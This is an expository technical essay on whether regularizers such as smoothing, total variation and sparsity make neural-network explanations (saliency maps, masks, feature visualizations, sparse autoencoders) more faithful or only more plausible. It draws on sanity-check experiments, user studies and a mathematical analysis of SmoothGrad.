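# Whether smoothing, total variation and sparsity make explanations of neural networks truer or only more plausible

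## What a regularizer adds to an explanation

A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from those numbers alone about why the network labels one photograph "gazelle" and another "truck". Researchers therefore compute explanations, which are smaller objects, often pictures, that describe part of what the network does. Most of their methods include a regularizer, which is any penalty, constraint or filter that favors some explanations over others for reasons other than how well they fit the network. It may favor smooth maps over speckled ones, natural-looking images over static, or short lists over long ones. The resulting explanations usually look better, but they may or may not describe the network more accurately.

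### Three kinds of explanation

A saliency map gives each part of an input a number for how much that part mattered to the output. The simplest one for images is a gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "gazelle" on the image x, the map holds the derivative ∂S/∂x at every pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The map is noisy and follows the animal only roughly. The noise is in the map's high frequencies, meaning the variation from one pixel to the next.

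A mask is a saliency map found by optimization, with values between 0 and 1 that mark which pixels to keep. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) search for the smallest region whose blurring sharply lowers the network's score for a class. For a picture of a Pekingese, the region they find is the dog's face.

Feature visualization synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows a unit of the image classifier GoogLeNet for which this procedure produces an image resembling the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers had the procedure produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to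 respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon similar to fur in texture and color.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and activation, is called a latent. *Position* (2025) describes early SAEs that worked directly on images, such as handwritten digits, and learned features like edges. Such an SAE might represent a 7 as a few strokes from a long list of possible ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models, where researchers hope each latent stands for a concept.

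### Fit plus penalty

One formula covers all of these. The explanation is whichever candidate e makes this sum smallest:

misfit(e, network) + λ · R(e)

The misfit is low when e agrees with the network, R(e) is the penalty, and λ sets how much extra misfit to accept for a lower penalty. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explanation this way for LIME, a method that approximates any classifier near one input with a simple linear model. LIME's misfit is the squared difference between the two models' outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, with more weight on copies close to the original. Its penalty is zero for explanations that use up to K words or image patches and infinite for those that use more, so the formula also covers hard constraints.

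| Explanation | Misfit | Common penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradient map | Squared distance from the raw gradient | Squared differences between neighboring pixels |
| Mask | Class score that survives the deletion | Deleted area, total variation |
| Feature visualization | The unit's activation, with a minus sign | Total variation, distance from natural images |
| Sparse autoencoder | Squared error in rebuilding the activations | L1 or L0 of the latents' activations |

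Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. It is zero for a flat image, small for a smooth or blocky one and large for speckle. Some papers add up absolute differences and others square them, and squaring penalizes a sharp edge more than a gradual one. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to TV under both definitions, but the same rise spread evenly over ten steps adds 1 with absolute differences and only 0.1 with squares. L0 is the number of active latents or pixels, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values.

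A raw gradient is the case λ = 0, which needs no search. When λ is above zero and the penalty is the squared differences between neighbors, the best map is a weighted average of nearby gradient values, so penalizing roughness is the same as blurring the map. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form for an SAE. An encoder computes latent activations f from the model's activations x, and a decoder rebuilds x as Df plus a constant, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity penalty on f. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latent activations.

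The formula can also be read in terms of probability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, describes a Bayesian approach in which a prior distribution over explanations encodes preferences such as sparsity. The probability of an explanation given the data is then proportional to its likelihood times its prior. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the likelihood term corresponds to the misfit and the prior term to λR(e). A regularizer therefore acts as a prior, an assumption about what the true explanation looks like. Total variation on a mask encodes the assumption that the pixels that matter lie together in patches, and an L1 penalty in an SAE encodes the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

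### Why fit alone leaves the answer open

The penalty matters because the misfit seldom has a single clear minimum. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi took the 1,000 numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final probabilities and searched for images that produce the same numbers. They show five visibly different reconstructions that are practically equivalent to the network. An image holds far more than 1,000 numbers, so many images must produce the same 1,000, and the penalty determines which of them a reader sees. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) treats feature visualization as the same minimization with a different misfit.

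Masks have the same problem. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that without a penalty, the best mask may simply keep or hide the whole image. When Fong and Vedaldi penalized only the mask's area, one mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artifacts in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Both masks lowered the score, so the network does respond to such patterns, although they would almost never appear in ordinary photographs.

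A mask can even support the wrong label. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) optimized a mask for the label "frog" on a picture of a bird. Their network had labeled the full picture correctly and given "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. On the masked picture, the probability of "frog" was about 0.71, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels. Every visible pixel came from the bird picture, but the shape of the grayed-out area also influenced the network. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that a method should be both complete, meaning that it can justify the label the network gives, and sound, meaning that it cannot justify other labels. Their frog mask already included a TV penalty, so the penalty had narrowed the choice of masks without making the method sound. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification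 on Black-Box Models* (2019) likewise reports that repeated runs of one mask search, with both TV and L1 penalties, produced different masks.

Reconstruction alone does not determine a dictionary, because replacing D with DA and f with A⁻¹f, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the reconstruction Df unchanged. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, but not all, since mixing the latents usually makes more of them active. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even noiseless data identify the true dictionary only under strong structural assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same data can yield different concepts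 in practice.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind does not resolve it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) uses the example of an epidemic. A thousand reported cases could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors found a tenth, or 2,000 of which they found half. A preference for small epidemics would select the second account, but the case count fits both equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more favorable to regularizers. It treats restricting the admissible explanations as the main remedy when several fit equally well, because an overly flexible class gives unstable answers. But it also notes that simplicity does not always leave a single explanation. Many incompatible circuits, meaning subsets of a network's parts that reproduce some behavior, remain after selecting for both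 accuracy and minimal size.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

If the penalty determines which explanation we get, someone has to check whether that explanation is a good one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that judging an explanation by eye measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes, while plausibility is how right it looks to a person, whatever the network computes. A person who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already have to understand the network, and would not need the explanation. Comparing a map with human annotations has a similar problem. In a photo of a gazelle, the annotation shows where the animal is, but the network may be relying on the grass.

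An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling when to trust the classifier, but the highlighting would not describe how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The argument has a limit, since a researcher who has planted a known mechanism in a network can check an explanation against it, but that check relies on the known mechanism and not on how the map looks. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation and loses something, and it is more useful to ask how much.

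In recent experiments, explanations became more plausible without becoming consistently more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to classify brain tumors in 3,064 MRI slices, with and without a penalty on saliency maps that fail to move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The penalty acts during training, so it changes the network as well as its maps. With it, the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumor in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Of three scores that test faithfulness by altering pixels and measuring the change in output, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences mean little. Earlier work had shown that tumor type in this dataset can be predicted from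 parts of the image outside the tumor, so a map that highlights those parts could be the more faithful one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested networks that could use a shortcut and found that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on it.

A viewer's approval is therefore not enough to test whether an explanation is faithful. One control is to compare the explanation with a null explanation, which is a map, image or dictionary that carries no information about the trained network, for instance because the same method produced it from a network with random weights. If the null explanation looks just as good, the explanation's appearance is not evidence that it is faithful.

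### Three effects of a regularizer

To claim that an explanation is accurate, a researcher must first name a target quantity, the fact about the network that the explanation should estimate. A regularizer can then do three things, sometimes all at once.

A regularizer can reduce error in an estimate. LIME estimates its scores from random samples of the network's behavior, so the scores contain chance variation, and a good prior removes some of it. Fong and Vedaldi list this among the purposes of a regularizer, which should help an explanation generalize beyond the samples used to find it.

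A regularizer can change the quantity that an explanation measures. The swirls on the cup correctly showed a small deletion that lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know how the network behaves under normal conditions, so they added TV, a coarse mask grid and random shifts of the image to find a deletion that was regular as well as small. That change is reasonable if the reader knows about it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) says these devices make the method's explanations visually compelling, but omits them from its summary of what the method computes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of saliency methods that none is free of assumptions, and ask authors to report the assumptions along with the map.

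A regularizer can also add content that did not come from the network. When a generator trained on photographs steers a feature visualization, the image looks very realistic, but *Feature Visualization* warns that viewers may be unable to tell which parts came from the network and which from the generator. Smilkov and colleagues describe a plainer case in methods that multiply the saliency map by the image. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the result even if the map had no edge there.

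### A plateau and a single pixel

The same smoothing filter can help or harm an explanation. Suppose the raw score at each pixel equals the true score plus an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected squared error is 1 everywhere. Then replace each score with the average over the 3-by-3 block around it. Averaging nine independent errors divides their variance by nine, to about 0.11.

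If the true scores form a flat plateau, all nine pixels have the same true score, so averaging them reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.11 without distorting the scores, except near the plateau's edge. If the truth is a single pixel of height 3 surrounded by zeros, the average at that pixel centers on 3/9, or 0.33. This is 2.67 too low, which adds 7.11 to the squared error. The remaining random error brings the total to about 7.2, compared with 1 for the raw score. Averaging increases the squared error at any lone pixel whose true height is more than about 1.06.

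The damage is easy to miss. Over a 10-by-10 image with that one important pixel, and ignoring the borders, mean squared error still drops from 1 to about 0.19, because the filter reduces the noise in all the empty pixels. It also spreads the important pixel into a 3-by-3 plateau, so the finished map looks much as it would if the truth had been a faint plateau. Filtering builds in the prior that neighboring pixels matter about equally. That prior helps when it is true of the network, but we can't tell whether it is by looking at the finished map.

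A gradient has no random error, because the computer calculates the derivative exactly, apart from rounding. The variance in the example is therefore 0, and averaging leaves the plateau's error at 0 but raises the lone pixel's from 0 to 7.11. As an estimate of the gradient, the smoothed map can be as accurate as the raw one but never more accurate, so anyone who prefers it must want to estimate something else, such as the average gradient over many slightly altered images. A map built from random samples does have random error, but a prior is only one way to reduce it. Taking nine times as many samples would also cut the variance to a ninth, at both the plateau and the lone pixel, without any assumption about shape. This would take more computing time, and in 2016 LIME already took around ten minutes to explain a single prediction of Google's Inception image classifier.

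## Why smooth and compact pictures look right to people

Blurring a saliency map makes it more like a photograph. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface, so their colors are nearly the same. Most large changes happen gradually across the scene or abruptly at the outline of an object. As a result, most of a photograph's power (squared contrast) is in its low frequencies. The power of each frequency component falls roughly with the square of its frequency. Each doubling of frequency has four times as many components as the one below it, each with about a quarter of the power, so every doubling holds about the same share of the total. An image 224 pixels wide covers just under seven doublings, from 1 cycle across the picture to 112, and the finest doubling holds about 15% of the power. In pixel noise, all components are equally strong, so the finest doubling holds about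 75%.

A raw gradient map looks more like noise than like a photograph, and blurring mostly removes the fine grain that causes this. A total variation penalty favors flat patches with few edges, and objects in photographs are mostly compact regions with clean outlines. A regularized map can therefore look like an object even if the network didn't rely on one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) smooths its maps to make them easier to interpret, but leaves open whether the noise this removes encodes real features of the network.

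Viewers also compare the map with the photograph beside it. If a map highlights the bird in a photo of a bird, they may accept it even when the network relied on something else, an error that *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias. For the same reason, they may reject a correct map that highlights the background. A smooth blob over the object and a sharp outline of it both pass this check, and a program can produce either without using the network.

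### Scrambling the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency maps depend on the trained network at all. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights cannot describe what the network learned. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs from ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output back to the input. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals. They also randomized single layers on their own, and repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

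Raw gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did the maps of Grad-CAM, a method that scores the cells of a coarse grid in a late layer and stretches the grid over the image. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when every weight was random. Most hidden units in these networks output zero when their input is negative, and an ordinary gradient passes back only through units whose input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradient values to zero at these units. This produces a crisp drawing of the object, and *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) still used a variant of the method for its "much clearer visualizations". In one of Adebayo and colleagues' examples, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and the guided backpropagation map from the trained network was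 virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with random weights.

Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, and the other, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. With both, viewers could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down almost at once. The multiplication made the bird visible, as it did the edge in Smilkov and colleagues' example. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result.

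They also ran an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. Its pictures looked very similar to those of guided backpropagation. A very small network helps explain why edges appear. Suppose it slides one 3-by-3 filter over a gray image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are on. Inside a uniform region the positions are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are untrained.

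In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but had learned no real relation between images and labels. The maps changed substantially for raw gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. But guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

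These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do. The tests are not evidence against smoothness either, since Grad-CAM passed, and its maps are soft blobs. By one of the similarity measures, however, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation, and such measures have biases of their own. Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does on its own maps, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites the test as evidence that visual inspection is not enough.

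### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In the same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image when the network is random. Their network divides the image x into small overlapping patches y₁, y₂ and so on. Each of its N filters wᵢ multiplies a patch and keeps the result if it is positive. The class score is a weighted sum of these results:

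S(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼ · max(0, wᵢ·yⱼ)

All the filter weights w and output weights v are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. At patch j, guided backpropagation draws

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢⱼ) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0]

where the bracket is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off. With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of its terms, and because v and w are independent, that average is a product of two simpler ones.

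The average of max(0, v) is c/√(2π), which is positive. A filter is on only if it points partly in the same direction as the patch. In directions perpendicular to the patch, its values are as often negative as positive, so they cancel in the average. The average filter, counting those that are off as zero, is therefore c/√(2π) times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, the patch scaled to length 1. This means guided backpropagation draws a scaled copy of each patch, and the overlapping copies add up to roughly the whole image if the patches have similar lengths ‖yⱼ‖ and we ignore the borders.

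An ordinary gradient has v where guided backpropagation has max(0, v). The average of v is zero, so in the ordinary gradient the copies of the photograph cancel and leave only noise. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative values, which stops the copies from cancelling, and the map looks sharp because it shows the photograph.

The approximation needs small patches. About 1,000 filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colors are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. In the experiments, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognizable cat. A network in which each unit took the entire image as input produced only noise, even with 4,096 hidden units.

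The proof covers random networks, and for trained ones Nie and colleagues rely on a rougher argument and on experiments. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the method recovers only part of the image, but nearly the same part for every class. In one experiment, a tiny change to a photo of a panda made the trained classifier VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues saw no effect of the weights on such maps, whereas Nie and colleagues found that training the convolutional layers, which process local patches, removed background from the map. Randomizing the later layers, which combine those patches into a class score, made almost no difference. A reader can therefore learn something from the map about which patches get through the early layers,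 but very little about why the network chose its label.

### Can people catch the network's mistakes?

If appearance is a poor guide, we can measure what people can do with a map, but many studies only measure which map people prefer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed participants four heatmaps of the same image and asked which gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation", which measures plausibility. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) likewise had 65 graduate students rate maps from networks trained with and without smoothing.

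*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks that classified pictures with captions written on them. The researchers knew roughly whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the classification. Fifty people tried to judge which mattered more from maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

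Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Every participant saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence score, and most also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, and another saw smoothed masks from a method that searches for the pixels that best support the label. A third saw a null explanation, a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table gives results for natural photographs of dogs, which the classifier labelled by breed.

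| Shown with the label | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Score and smoothed mask | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Score and object map | 71.2% | 46.2% |

People who saw the smoothed masks accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect. Over all the dog pictures, including some altered to fool the classifier, they were right 56.7% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw only the confidence score (61.7%). People who saw the object map rejected more labels in general, which partly explains why it looks best for catching errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps mark a large part of the dog's body without singling out the feature that identifies the breed.

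On everyday ImageNet pictures, people who saw any of the three heatmaps beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people who saw only the confidence score, once the results were weighted to match the full dataset. But one of the three was the object map, and the differences among them were not significant, so the benefit may not have come from information about the classifier. The researchers dropped raw gradients after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so the study can't isolate the effect of smoothing either.

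Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%. Participants often trusted wrong predictions, but without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell how much of that trust the maps caused. In the dog experiment, acceptance was 67% without explanations, 69% with Grad-CAM and 73% with smoothed masks.

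In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps for a bird, one for each possible label, and picked the map for the correct label without seeing the labels' names. They succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26%, about chance, when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the map covered the object. Agreement with the visible object is therefore at most part of what persuades people. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, which is a reason to give more weight to the four-choice task.

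*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found benefits, but also many null effects and some harm. The maps usually helped people understand or predict the AI only where it was wrong, and usually helped them interpret the image only where the AI was right. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect. Even in tasks about the AI, maps may not help with its errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who used saliency maps to predict a network's output did worse than chance on the images it got wrong.

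### When smoothing helped people predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared raw and smoothed gradients directly. They recruited 1,150 people and kept 723 after screening. Participants completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image, then predicted the network's output on seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed from the image alone. Each group's score is its accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

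| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, from the image alone | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM helped people significantly in this task, but the raw gradient did not. In the leaf task, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad helped, while Grad-CAM's effect was not significant. None of the maps helped in the fox task.

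Colin and colleagues suggest that feature size explains the difference. A stretch of snow is large, and a raw gradient breaks it into specks that a reader can mistake for many separate features. Leaf veins and margins are fine, so the raw gradient shows them well enough. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to pick out the veins. This fits the earlier example of the plateau and the single pixel, in which smoothing helps only if the truth is smooth. But the explanation was made after the fact and rests on three tasks with about 30 people per group. The researchers also report significance only against the group without maps, not between raw and smoothed gradients. For the foxes, they suspect a limit that smoothing cannot remove. A map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not what it detects there, and the highlighted parts of the two species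 look much alike.

### The case for readability

Researchers who smooth their maps can reasonably reply that an explanation nobody can read is useless, however faithful it is. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of a network's weights, which is perfectly faithful but which no one could use to predict the network's next answer. Some of their data support the reply. In the husky task, the most useful maps were the simplest, as measured by how much an image-compression program could shrink them, but the leaf task gave no clear result. A standard faithfulness score, which measures how much the network's output falls when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict usefulness and may have been slightly negatively related to it.

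But the control maps were readable too, and people who saw them did no better than people with no maps in two of the three tasks and only 2% better in the third. To help people, a readable map also has to carry information about the network, preferably information they can check. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about documents and shows its evidence. Participants could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and often found the correct answer from the evidence alone. Text explanations can also mislead when they present only one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), one such type of explanation led people to accept many wrong answers from a language model, while explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of an answer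 produced the least false trust.

Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation can miss differences in how well it helps them judge a network. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) tested whether participants could tell when a network would recognize a facial expression correctly. They did better with visual explanations based on facial muscle movements than with pixel heatmaps or no explanation, but their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

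## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad, which helped people in the husky task, does not filter the saliency map. It changes the photograph many times and averages the results. A program adds independent Gaussian noise to every color value in the image, computes the gradient of the class score on this noisy copy, repeats both steps with fresh noise, and averages the gradients pixel by pixel:

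SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues liked the maps best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value, though the ideal σ varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

They had noticed that a network's derivatives fluctuate sharply. When they moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that the two looked the same, the derivatives at a single pixel changed significantly, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the gradient at any one point. But they allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and wrote that they could not tell in advance whether the noise in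 the gradients "reflects an underlying truth about how networks perform classification".

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare the maps against, so they judged them by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the maps for two objects in the same picture differed. In a sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than raw gradient maps. However, averaging also made guided backpropagation maps more coherent, and those maps barely depend on the network's weights. Greater coherence is therefore not evidence that averaging recovers something about the network.

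### The gradient of a blurred function

Mathematically, we can say exactly what SmoothGrad computes. Let f be the class score, and let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be its average over all noisy copies of x. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows, so it estimates the gradient of f_σ, a blurred version of the network's function. Sarpong and Commey note that this holds as long as the gradient does not grow too fast far from x. Nobody trained f_σ or tested how well it classifies. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls such a function an implicit surrogate with unknown properties.

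SmoothGrad blurs the network's scores across noisy copies of the image, while a spatial filter blurs neighboring pixels of the map. If the network were linear, every noisy copy would have the same gradient, and SmoothGrad would leave a speckled map unchanged. It assumes that rapid changes in the network's function do not matter, but makes no assumption about neighboring pixels.

The noisy copies are also fairly far from the original. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If σ is 15% of the pixel range, almost every copy is at a distance of about 0.15 · √150,528 from the original, or 58 times the full range of one value. The average therefore contains very little information about the image's immediate surroundings.

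The identity also requires signed gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. But Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging means the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

### A line with a ripple

A function of one variable shows what the blur does:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(200x)

Its graph is a line of slope 1 with a ripple that is 0.01 high and repeats every 0.031. The ripple is hard to see, but it makes the derivative, 1 + 2cos(200x), swing between −1 and 3.

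Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a sine or cosine of kx by exp(−k²σ²/2). With k = 200 and σ = 0.02, this factor is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The smoothed gradient is 1 + 2·exp(−8)·cos(200x), which stays between 0.9993 and 1.0007.

Whether 1 is the right value depends on the size of the step. Starting from x = 0, a step of 0.1 raises f by 0.109, or 1.09 per unit, which is much closer to SmoothGrad's value of 1 than to the raw gradient of 3. A step of 0.001 raises f by 0.00299, or 2.99 per unit, so the raw gradient is nearly right and SmoothGrad's value is too low by a factor of three. If σ were 0.002 instead, smoothing would multiply the ripple's contribution to the gradient by 0.92, leaving most of it in place. Readers therefore need to know σ to tell what size of step the map describes.

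These values assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the average would have a random error of about 0.2, because the individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 1.4. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that the error vanishes as the number of copies grows, and that the limit depends only on the kernel used for the blur.

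This seems to conflict with *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, in which Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They wrote the average as a series that starts with the raw gradient and adds terms containing its higher derivatives, and they found no separate term for smoothing. But the added terms do the smoothing. For the ripple at x = 0, the series begins 3 − 16 + 64 − 171 and sums to 1.0007. The series also requires the function to have higher derivatives. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, so Seo and colleagues treat them as approximations of smooth functions.

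A theorem about raw gradients gives a reason to average. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the function might behave at other points. For tabular data, they show that a raw gradient is never informative if all we know is that the function stays very close to some straight line. This is because changing the function in a tiny region around x can give it almost any gradient there without affecting its values at a finite sample of other points. Gradients become informative when there is a limit on how fast they can change.

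Averaging removes this problem for nearly straight functions. In one dimension, the smoothed gradient also equals E[ε · f(x + ε)]/σ², which contains values of f but no derivatives. So if f stays within δ of a line, the smoothed gradient is within 0.8 · δ/σ of the line's slope, however fast the ripple. For δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.4, and in the example it was below 0.001.

### The best linear fit around an input

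Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including SmoothGrad and LIME, all approximate the network with a simple model. The methods differ in which altered inputs the simple model should fit and in how they measure the misfit. For SmoothGrad, the simple model is linear with weights w, and the misfit is

E‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖²

SmoothGrad gives the slope of the best linear fit over a Gaussian neighborhood of x, because the mean gradient minimizes the fitting error. As σ shrinks to zero, this slope approaches the raw gradient. In the ripple example, SmoothGrad gives the slope of a line fitted over a few hundredths on either side of x, while the raw gradient is the slope of the tangent at x.

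Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation fits well in every neighborhood unless the network is as simple as the model that approximates it. To illustrate this, they took a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, altered the features each method ranked as least important, and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME and integrated gradients were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and raw gradients did best. A test can therefore favor a method simply because both alter the input in the same way.

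The choice of neighborhood therefore helps define what is being measured. Finding tiny changes that fool a classifier requires the raw gradient, while checking whether the classifier relies on snow requires measuring the effect of a large change. However, adding random noise to a photograph is not much like removing the snow.

Some evidence suggests that moderate averaging describes larger changes better. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured infidelity, the squared error when a map predicts how the output will change as the input changes. On handwritten digits, infidelity first fell and then rose as the noise increased, while the maps' sensitivity to small changes in the input fell throughout. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad faces a trade-off of this kind between robustness and faithfulness.

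### Stability across training sets

Two networks can have similar outputs but very different raw gradients. Suppose one network has learned the rippled line above and another has learned x + 0.01 · sin(200x + 3). At x = 0, their raw gradients are 3 and −0.98, but their smoothed gradients are both about 1.

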